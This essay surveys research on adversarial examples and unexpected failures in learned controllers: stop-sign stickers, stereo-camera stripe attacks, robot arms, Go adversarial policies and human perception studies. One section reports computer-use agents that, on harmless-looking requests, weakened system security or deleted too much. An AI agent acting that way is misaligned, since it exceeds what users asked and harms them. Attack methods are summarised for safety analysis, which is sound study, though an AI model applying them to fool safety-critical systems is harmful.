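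Of these accounts, this one makes the unsafe inputs hardest to describe. They would fill almost none of the input space but lie close to nearly every other input, so nearly every row of a context table would contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the spheres are ordinary errors, and that there is no hope of finding a characteristic that marks them as the result of tampering.

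How much of this applies to photographs depends on the assumptions. One is that the model makes some errors. A simpler network, trained on unlimited data from the same spheres, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When it trained on only a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients that determine its boundary were wrong, but the high dimension allowed these mistakes to cancel out on a typical point, and its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

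The bound also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, which images are not. For handwritten digits, the same researchers constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would thus have allowed errors about five times further away than the network's.

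Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the even spread with a weaker condition. Think of each picture as a point in a cube whose sides are the pixel values from 0 to 1. Let U be the greatest density that a class of pictures reaches anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that the class fills the cube evenly. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is then either already misclassified or within straight-line distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

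1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99.9%, and a change of that size is small compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is 388 long for a 224 × 224 picture. But if the pictures in a class use only half the range of each pixel value and fill that smaller cube evenly, U is 2^150,528. The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, which is a third of the diagonal and too large to count as a small change.

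The theorem also covers every possible way of sorting pictures, including a person sorting them by eye. If changes of length 1 don't fool people, photographs must be far more concentrated than the even case. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. If every pixel of a digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the number of dimensions goes up, but the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows only in proportion to the length of the picture. CIFAR-10 pictures and digits enlarged in this way have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136), yet networks that sort CIFAR-10 pictures are much easier to fool. The researchers suspect that this is because CIFAR-10 pictures vary more. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data and on how one measures a change.

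No later result has closed the gap between these theorems and practice. Bastounis and colleagues compare a dozen theorems of this type and find the general explanation plausible, but acknowledge that rigorous results still don't match what happens in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Unsafe camera images may still form a thin set that extends everywhere, but these theorems don't establish that.

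### Useful patterns that people cannot see

None of this explains why a change that fools one network so often fools another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks have learned the same real patterns in the data. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the label well, but people can't make sense of them and a small change can reverse them. Networks learn them because training favours any pattern that helps predict labels, whether or not a person would use it. An attacker can reverse these patterns without changing the shapes that people see.

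To test this, they trained a network on pictures that, to a person, had the wrong labels. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. Then they altered the picture slightly until an already trained network classified it as a cat, and stored the altered picture with the label "cat". A person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested the new network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

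If the changes were meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. It got 63.3% right when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a second version, they gave every picture in a class the label of the next class on the list. This is a harder test because, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out, the visible features now predict the training labels too. If every dog is labelled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs frogs. The network trained this way still got 43.7% of the ordinary pictures right, so it must have learned a good deal from the changes that nobody can see.

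On this account, the unsafe inputs follow patterns that people have no words for. Two pictures in the same row of the analyst's table differ in a real variable that also helps to predict the label in ordinary data. If the analyst could add that variable as a column, the row might no longer be mixed. The experiment shows that such variables exist and that a second network can learn them, but not how many there are or whether people could learn to recognize them.

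The claim soon drew published comments. In *A Discussion of 'Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features'*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. These examples reflected flaws in a particular network and had no basis in the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such cases exist, and noted that their failure to transfer fits the idea that other attacks transfer because of shared features. Researchers now generally allow for both kinds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls the kind that comes from network flaws "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of trained weights.

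Bugs are worse for an analyst than non-robust features because a description of one trained network's bugs would apply only to that network, and might be out of date as soon as engineers retrained it. Non-robust features come from the data, so a description of them could still apply after retraining.

### Many features in the same neurons

Since 2022, research on how networks store information has offered another explanation. Each layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers often find that a concept, such as a colour or a type of animal, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and they call such a concept a feature. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but some networks with a layer of that size distinguish 1,000 classes. The directions then have to overlap, which is called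 superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the consequence as an equation. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, then a reading of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. In an ordinary picture only a few features are active at a time, so it stays small. Suppose, though, that the direction for "person in the doorway" overlaps with 200 others by 0.1 each. An attacker who shifts each of those features by 0.05, always in the harmful direction, changes the reading by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. This could be enough to hide the person. It is the weighted sum from the start of the section again, with features in place of pixels.

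The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper left open how much this mattered for practical networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons, and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, apart from one dip in vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

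Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real image network, since nobody can yet adjust superposition in such a network and observe the effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to separate a layer's activity into individual features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary pictures activated about 126 features on average, and pictures attacked by projected gradient descent activated about 351. Pictures attacked by the fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so not every attack greatly increases the number of active features. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with the wrong labels. They think a new network could learn from the invisible changes because those changes carried overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

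Stevinson and colleagues made more precise predictions. In a small linear network, they could calculate the best attack from the directions of the features alone. Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred from one network to another, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements. When a network had enough neurons to keep its classes at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

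The pattern was weaker in image classifiers. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They measured how each attack changed the scores of classes other than its source and target, and compared those changes with the ones predicted from the overlaps between classes. For instance, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two neurons for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten neurons, so something other than overlap between the classes must have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

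Where superposition is the cause, the dangerous changes follow a rule that a program can compute from the network's numbers. Part of the rule can be translated into words, such as "slightly less horse, slightly more ship". These words describe the network's process model, not the scene, which contains no horse or ship. An analyst who put them in a context table would be recording the controller's error about the scene. For now, this translation works mainly at the output, where the class labels supply the names. In earlier layers, researchers first have to discover what the features are.

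## Do such failures reach real control actions, and do they happen without an attacker?

In a car, several programs process a label before it affects the brakes, and any of them may keep an error from having an effect. It also matters whether an attacker produced the input, because a carmaker can reasonably leave sabotage to its security department. The argument about descriptions requires a safe input and an unsafe one that people cannot tell apart. Many unexpected failures do not meet this requirement, because anyone can see how the harmful input differs from a harmless one, and an analyst who knows about the difference can add a variable for it.

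### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car that uses a camera to detect and obey stop signs typically works in four stages. A trained network called the detector marks the signs in each frame. A tracker links the marks across successive frames and keeps a list of objects that have lasted long enough to count as real. A planner chooses a path and speed based on this list. A control program turns the plan into steering and braking.

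The tracker can make up for many of the detector's errors. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, can detect the sign from 25 metres away, and has to start braking at 15 metres. It covers the ten metres in between in about three quarters of a second, during which a camera running at 20 frames a second captures 15 frames. If stickers on the sign make the detector miss it in 70% of frames, independently in each frame, the detector misses it in all 15 only 0.5% of the time. Even if the tracker needs three detections before it accepts a sign, it gets them on 87% of approaches. But the stickers don't change between frames, so real misses tend to come in runs, and the tracker may help less than this.

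Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, followed such errors through all four stages. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while the simulator dropped detections at random at those rates. The attacks made the detectors miss the sign about 45% of the time on average, and 71% in the most effective case. Yet no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of three common speeds.

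The published detection rates suggest that the 71% overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over nine ranges of distance, and in five of them the detector never recognized an unaltered sign either. In the four ranges within 20 metres, the detector missed the altered sign 35% of the time on average and the unaltered one 24%. Between 10 and 20 metres, where a car at these speeds has to begin braking, it recognized the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers worked best at very short range, when the sign was already on the tracker's list.

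The tracker did not protect the car when Wang and colleagues designed new patterns for the distances at which failing to detect a stop sign would affect braking. The rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points. An error reaches the car's control actions if it lasts for the whole period in which later stages could still correct it.

### Stickers and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Most later attacks targeted only research networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a much broader test on four recent cars, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States.

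The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two research networks and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs, and each car could read one or both kinds, which gave 30 combinations to test. They set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past each one three times at 5 mph.

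In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop sign and one particular car, it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original publications had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to networks the attacker had not used.

One probable reason is that many cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A car with this kind of memory needs only one good look, so an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could have detected it. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the sign is

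xᵐ.

A fake sign, on the other hand, has to fool the detector only once, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes a fake one appear 97% of the time. The memory that compensates for missed signs also retains false ones. The researchers did not test fake signs on the cars, but they estimated the effect from measurements on research networks. For one published method, they put the success rate at 45% for hiding a sign and 88% for faking one when the attacker has a copy of the network.

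Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the research networks for most of the attacks to transfer, but Wang and colleagues could not settle the question without access to the software. They also measured only whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked, so the errors reached the driver's display but may not have affected a control action.

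Anyone could see the stickers, although a person would still have read the signs correctly, so the tests don't provide pairs of inputs that people cannot tell apart. The car that failed missed two of the six altered stop signs and read the other four, so the variable "stickers on the sign" would help little in predicting when it fails. To separate the missed signs from the others, an analyst would need a description of the sticker patterns, and the researchers did not test whether people could provide one.

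### Stripes and emergency braking

After a missed stop sign, the later stages have a second or more to recover. They have much less time in emergency braking, because a controller that waits for confirmation may hit the obstacle. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) studied an error that gets past the later stages because they have so little time to correct it.

They worked on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance to the point is

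Z = fB/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the two cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, an obstacle 10 metres away produces a shift of 8.4 pixels. If its surface has a repeating pattern, several points look alike and the software may match the wrong ones. A mismatch of four pixels would put the obstacle at 6.8 metres or at 19 metres.

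With one commercial camera, Bhupathiraju and colleagues could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. A controller that required a full second of consistent readings before braking would ignore such a brief attack, but at 40 km/h the car would travel about 11 metres towards a real obstacle before it reacted.

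Here the error does become an unsafe control action, because the car brakes hard for no reason. The trigger is easy to describe, since people can see a striped or checkered surface and an analyst can write "repeating pattern on an object ahead" in a context table. That row would still include both safe and unsafe cases, because not every railing or fence makes a car brake, but the analyst would know what to test. The researchers also proposed a defence that uses the similarity of competing matches to find and suppress false distances.

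Bhupathiraju and colleagues found a similar weakness in trained networks and in two conventional, hand-written matching algorithms, so the failure doesn't depend on learning. It doesn't depend on an attacker either. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the lead researcher, Sara Rampazzi, said that such errors "can also happen naturally", and the article gives the stripes on a fence as an example. However, the experiments used patterns that the researchers had chosen.

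### Small shifts and neighbouring frames

The clearest cases of natural failure without a visible cause come from older work on image classifiers. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) showed that moving a picture by a few pixels could drastically change the answers of three widely used networks. A car camera's image shifts by this much whenever the car hits a bump. In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) had reported similar errors after combined shifts and rotations, but they searched for the worst combination and allowed rotations that a person would easily notice.

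Video provides a more natural test because nobody alters the pictures. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took sets of neighbouring frames from two video collections, and human reviewers removed frames that looked too different from the others in their set. The researchers counted a classifier as correct only if it was right on every frame in the set. By this measure, the median classifier's accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than on single frames in one collection and 10 points lower in the other.

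These pairs come close to what the strong claim requires. Reviewers judged the frames similar, no attacker took part, and the network was right on one frame and wrong on the next. The image whose label changed from space shuttle to submarine after ordinary compression is a similar case. But all these networks are several years old, and they labelled single pictures. A tracker would have compensated for many of the errors in the videos, as long as the detector recovered within a few frames.

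### Robots after a small change of scene

Some recent robots have no separate tracker or planner. Instead, a single learned controller, called a vision-language-action model, takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It receives new pictures as the arm moves, so it has a chance to correct its mistakes, but it doesn't first turn the pictures into a list of named objects.

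Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The best models complete more than 95% of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual test scenes differ from the training scenes only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small for a person to see. When they made larger changes, such as moving the objects further or modifying the task, success rates often fell to zero. One model reached for a bottle that was no longer there, and another made its usual movements after the researchers replaced the instruction with random letters.

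This evidence points away from the strong claim. The models coped with changes too small to see and failed after visible ones. The boundary even had a rough description in one variable. Two of the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested failed completely once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and the strongest lasted until about 0.4. (The tiny changes were random, however, and a search for the most harmful small change might have given a different result.)

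In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the possible causes more carefully by varying seven factors one at a time, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Changing the viewpoint or the starting pose hurt performance most. Rewording the instruction mattered less, partly because some models hardly used it. One of them did almost as well on one group of tasks without any instruction.

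Newer models do better on the same tests, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that succeeds in 87.8% of the altered scenes overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeds in 80.0% of 10,030 altered scenes without additional training for them.

| Model | Source | Usual scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
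| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

In one extreme case, rewording the instruction did not affect the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), but moving the camera cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%. An analyst could describe each model's weak contexts in ordinary words, but would have to do it again for the next model.

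Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *LIBERO-MOR*. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, to seven models, and compared every disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same task from the same starting conditions. Success rates were 79% to 97% without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them.

They grouped the disturbances by where they entered the control loop. The models kept on average 74% of their normal success rate when the disturbance was in the scene, such as an extra object on the table. They kept 61% when it affected the commands on their way to the motors, and between 54% and 56% when it affected the camera pictures, the instruction or the arm's readings of its own position. The models kept 70% of their normal success rate when some commands were lost, but 48% when commands were delayed, which fits the STPA category for actions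 that come too late.

False readings of the gripper's position were among the most harmful disturbances, and cut the models' success rate to 39% of normal. A person watching the robot would notice nothing wrong with the scene, but an analyst can still describe the condition, because a faulty position reading is a familiar cause of a wrong process model.

All these robot tests ran in simulation, and they measured unfinished tasks, not injuries or damage. An arm that closes its gripper in the wrong place has failed its task, but it has acted unsafely only if the movement creates a hazard, such as pinching somebody's hand.

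### Harmless requests to computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. Its outputs are control actions in a fairly literal sense, since they can delete files or change security settings. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmless instructions that led such agents to do damage.

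The study started from 66 ordinary tasks in a standard test collection. For each task, a language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur and a small change to the instruction that might make it more likely. After each attempt, an automatic evaluator examined what the agent had done, and the instruction was revised up to ten times. Other language models checked that each version still sounded like a realistic request and didn't ask for the harm. In one example, the user wanted a new account with limited rights, and the agent switched on password logins for the whole system, which weakened the security of every account.

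For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search succeeded with 72.5% of the starting points for basic operating system tasks and 60.8% for multi-application tasks. These figures cover only tasks that, in their original wording, the agent had completed five times without harm. For Claude 4.5 Opus, a larger model, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7% on a smaller sample. Human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the harmful cases they checked, so the true rates are probably about a fifth lower. Around one starting point in ten led Haiku to harm that the evaluator rated high or critical.

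Nobody in these experiments meant any harm, but the wordings were not a random sample of what users type. Most of the successful ones needed at least one revision. The percentages measure how often a determined search finds a harmful wording, and are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would come across one.

The safe and unsafe inputs here were visibly different sentences, but people could not easily predict that one of them would cause trouble. Jones and colleagues used a program to group the successful wordings and found recurring patterns, such as vague requests to clean up that led agents to delete too much. "The request leaves the scope of a deletion open" is a usable description of an unsafe context, although a very broad one. The wordings carried over only partly to other agents. On each of seven other agents, between 35% and 54% of the 117 wordings confirmed by human reviewers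 caused harm in at least one of three runs.

### Right once and right every time

The agents' results varied between runs, which complicates the idea of a set of unsafe inputs. A trained network is a fixed function, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to a safe action in one run and an unsafe one in another. No description of the inputs can separate these two cases. Each input then has a probability of failure instead of being either inside or outside U.

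Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models from leading companies, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

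The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from lack of ability. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it reliably was 80 percentage points.

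Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. A small error rate adds up when a system has to be right every time, as a controller does, so the lower figure doesn't show that close variants are unusually likely to cause errors. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

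People can tell the variants in a family apart, so these failures are unexpected rather than indistinguishable. Repeated tries at one question are indistinguishable in the strictest sense, because the input is identical, but inconsistent answers to them support a different conclusion than adversarial examples do. Engineers could remove the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable answer, and any remaining inconsistency would again depend on differences between inputs. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason not to dismiss the older results on image classifiers as obsolete. However, the test measured only answers, and no machine acted on them.

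### Do deliberate attacks belong to security?

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards, for good reasons. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, and no improvement to the network would help. Attackers also adapt to whatever engineers do, and some remedies, such as prosecuting people who tamper with signs, have nothing to do with engineering. On this view, adversarial examples, like cut brake lines, don't belong in a hazard analysis.

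The division works only if dangerous inputs don't occur without an attacker. Striped fences give reason to doubt this, since a pattern has the same effect on a stereo camera whether a saboteur or a builder put it there. Robots fail when somebody moves the camera, and agents can do damage when a well-meaning user leaves out a detail. These are failures of the intended functionality by any reasonable definition. They also share some causes with attacks, because a network that makes errors on images with ordinary noise also makes errors on images very close to the clean ones.

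The reply defends the strong claim less well. The natural failures that led to harmful or unsuccessful actions involved visible stripes, moved cameras or different sentences, while those with almost no visible cause were wrong labels on single pictures. It is hard to find an experiment in which a change nobody could notice led to a dangerous control action without an attacker.

Such events may be too rare for an experiment to catch. A million cars, each driving an hour a day and recording 20 frames a second, produce 72 billion frames a day. If one frame in a billion were an unsafe input that looked harmless, the cars would encounter 72 of them a day. Most of these errors would last for a single frame, and trackers would filter them out. As with the doorway picture, random variation rarely produces the precise combination of pixel changes that an attacker would choose. Ordinary driving will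 therefore expose failures that occur on a noticeable share of inputs, but it may never trigger many of the failures that an attacker can find.

Leaving attacks to security specialists is still a sensible way to divide the work, but the hazard analyst still has to deal with failures that involve no attacker. As the neighbouring video frames show, a network can be right about one picture and wrong about a nearly identical one when nobody has tampered with either.

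## Can people tell the inputs apart, or describe the failures once they are found?

The argument about unsafe contexts depends on two claims. The first is that people would describe an adversarial example and its original in the same way. The second is that people couldn't describe the unsafe inputs even if they had found many of them. Psychologists have tested the first claim in the lab. Evidence on the second comes from the board game Go, software testing and recalls of driverless cars.

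### Guessing a network's wrong answers

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess what a network had mistaken a picture for. They told 1,800 online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to pick the machine's answer from a list.

Several of Zhou and Firestone's experiments used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. When participants chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Other experiments used handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading texture. In every experiment, more than 80% of the participants did better than chance.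 Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a network's errors.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that "better than chance" can be a very low bar. When participants chose among 48 labels for each of 48 patterns, guessing would produce one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the network. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have agreed with it. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

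| Pictures | Labels or pictures to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 60% | 50% |

They also suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and shapes, so for ten of the abstract patterns they offered wrong labels that fitted the visible features equally well. One pattern, which the network called a volcano, contained a bright orange curve, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. With newly made static patterns, people did no better than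 chance on any picture.

Even the higher figures would be of limited use to a hazard analyst, who needs to know which pictures will cause errors. The participants were told that every picture had caused an error and only had to guess which error. None of these experiments used the tiny changes that make adversarial examples so hard to describe. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They thought such pictures mattered less, partly because a small rotation usually restores the right answer, and partly because people may miss the change only because of the limits of their eyes or their screens. Even if those limits explain why people can't see the change, knowing this doesn't help an analyst describe it.

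### Small changes that influence people

In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether changes to pictures designed to fool networks could also mislead people (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*). They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the human eye does, then designed each change to fool all ten at once. Then 38 people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

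The changes were fairly large, at 32 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They were visible, but someone with unlimited time would still have recognized the animal. As a control, the researchers turned the same change upside down before adding it to the picture, which preserved its size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks. People made more errors when the change was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of this design.

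A further test showed that the changes did more than make the pictures unclear. Participants saw a picture of something that was neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, altered to make networks more likely to label it "dog". When forced to choose between cat and dog, participants picked dog more than half the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, because an analyst at a desk has much longer than a fifteenth of a second, and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the picture might be an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their answers shifted with the question,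 so they were not simply choosing the less distorted picture.

The effect was real but small. Across all sizes of change, people chose the version altered towards the class in question about 6 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only 2 levels, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to design the changes.

The side-by-side experiments each had a weakness. Asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd, and people may interpret the question differently. In another version, both pictures showed a cat, one altered to look more catlike to networks and the other altered to look less catlike. That question is more natural, but people may have picked the sharper picture. The results were all in the same direction, though. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that participants preferred changes designed on a type of network that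 relies more on shape. These changes tended to follow the edges in the original picture, which hints at what people were responding to, but the correlation between a change's edge strength and people's choices was only 0.16.

### A glance, a forced choice and a measurement

People are therefore slightly sensitive to small adversarial changes. But an analyst needs a variable whose value someone can determine for a particular input, and a 52% preference is far too weak for that. If the preference were the same for every pair of pictures, identifying the right version 95% of the time would take a majority vote of about 1,700 independent judgements. Participants could also compare both versions, whereas a person reviewing frames from a car's camera usually has only the recorded frame.

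The change rarely affected what people thought the picture showed. Participants made relatively few errors when classifying single pictures with changes of up to 16 levels. With changes of 32 levels and unlimited time, they confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the upside-down control, but Veerabadran and colleagues note that changes this large may have covered important details. An analyst filling in a context table would therefore nearly always put the original and altered pictures in the same row.

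A program can find every difference between two image files, including those too small for people to see, by subtracting one from the other. But this only works for someone who already has the harmless image. An analyst with a single file has to look for signs of tampering instead, and Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to expect that to be nearly as hard as building a robust classifier.

For plainly visible changes, such as stickers and noisy patches, the analyst would have to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The guessing experiments did not test whether people can do this.

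### How a search beat the strongest Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then examines possible continuations. The number of positions it examines for each move is its number of visits. With 4,096 visits, it is already much better than the best human players.

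Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started with random moves and learned only from its own turns. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run KataGo but didn't need to examine the network's internal numbers.

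The first weakness the attacker found involved passing, which ends a game of Go when both players do it. The attacker induced KataGo to pass while a few enemy stones remained in KataGo's large territory. Under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training, that territory then didn't count. The attacker used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any search. This failure was easy to describe, so the researchers wrote a rule that prohibited KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result. With that rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

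They repeated the search against KataGo with the rule in place. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker found a quite different strategy. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even with ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it.

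It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the group. Typically, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often one move before.

To understand the error, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring of stones and one with the ring broken. The network's activity was similar for both positions up to its 25th layer, but in the 26th a few groups of neurons responded very differently. As with adversarial photographs, a small change in the input made a large difference inside the network, but here a person can see and describe the change.

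One of the researchers, a Go expert, then studied records of the attacker's games and learned to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional could expect to beat any opponent.

The ring strategy, described in words, carried over to other programs better than the automated attacker that had produced the examples. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People using the strategy beat both, as well as two further programs. A person can adapt the strategy when a program makes an unexpected reply, but the attacker kept planning as if its opponent were KataGo.

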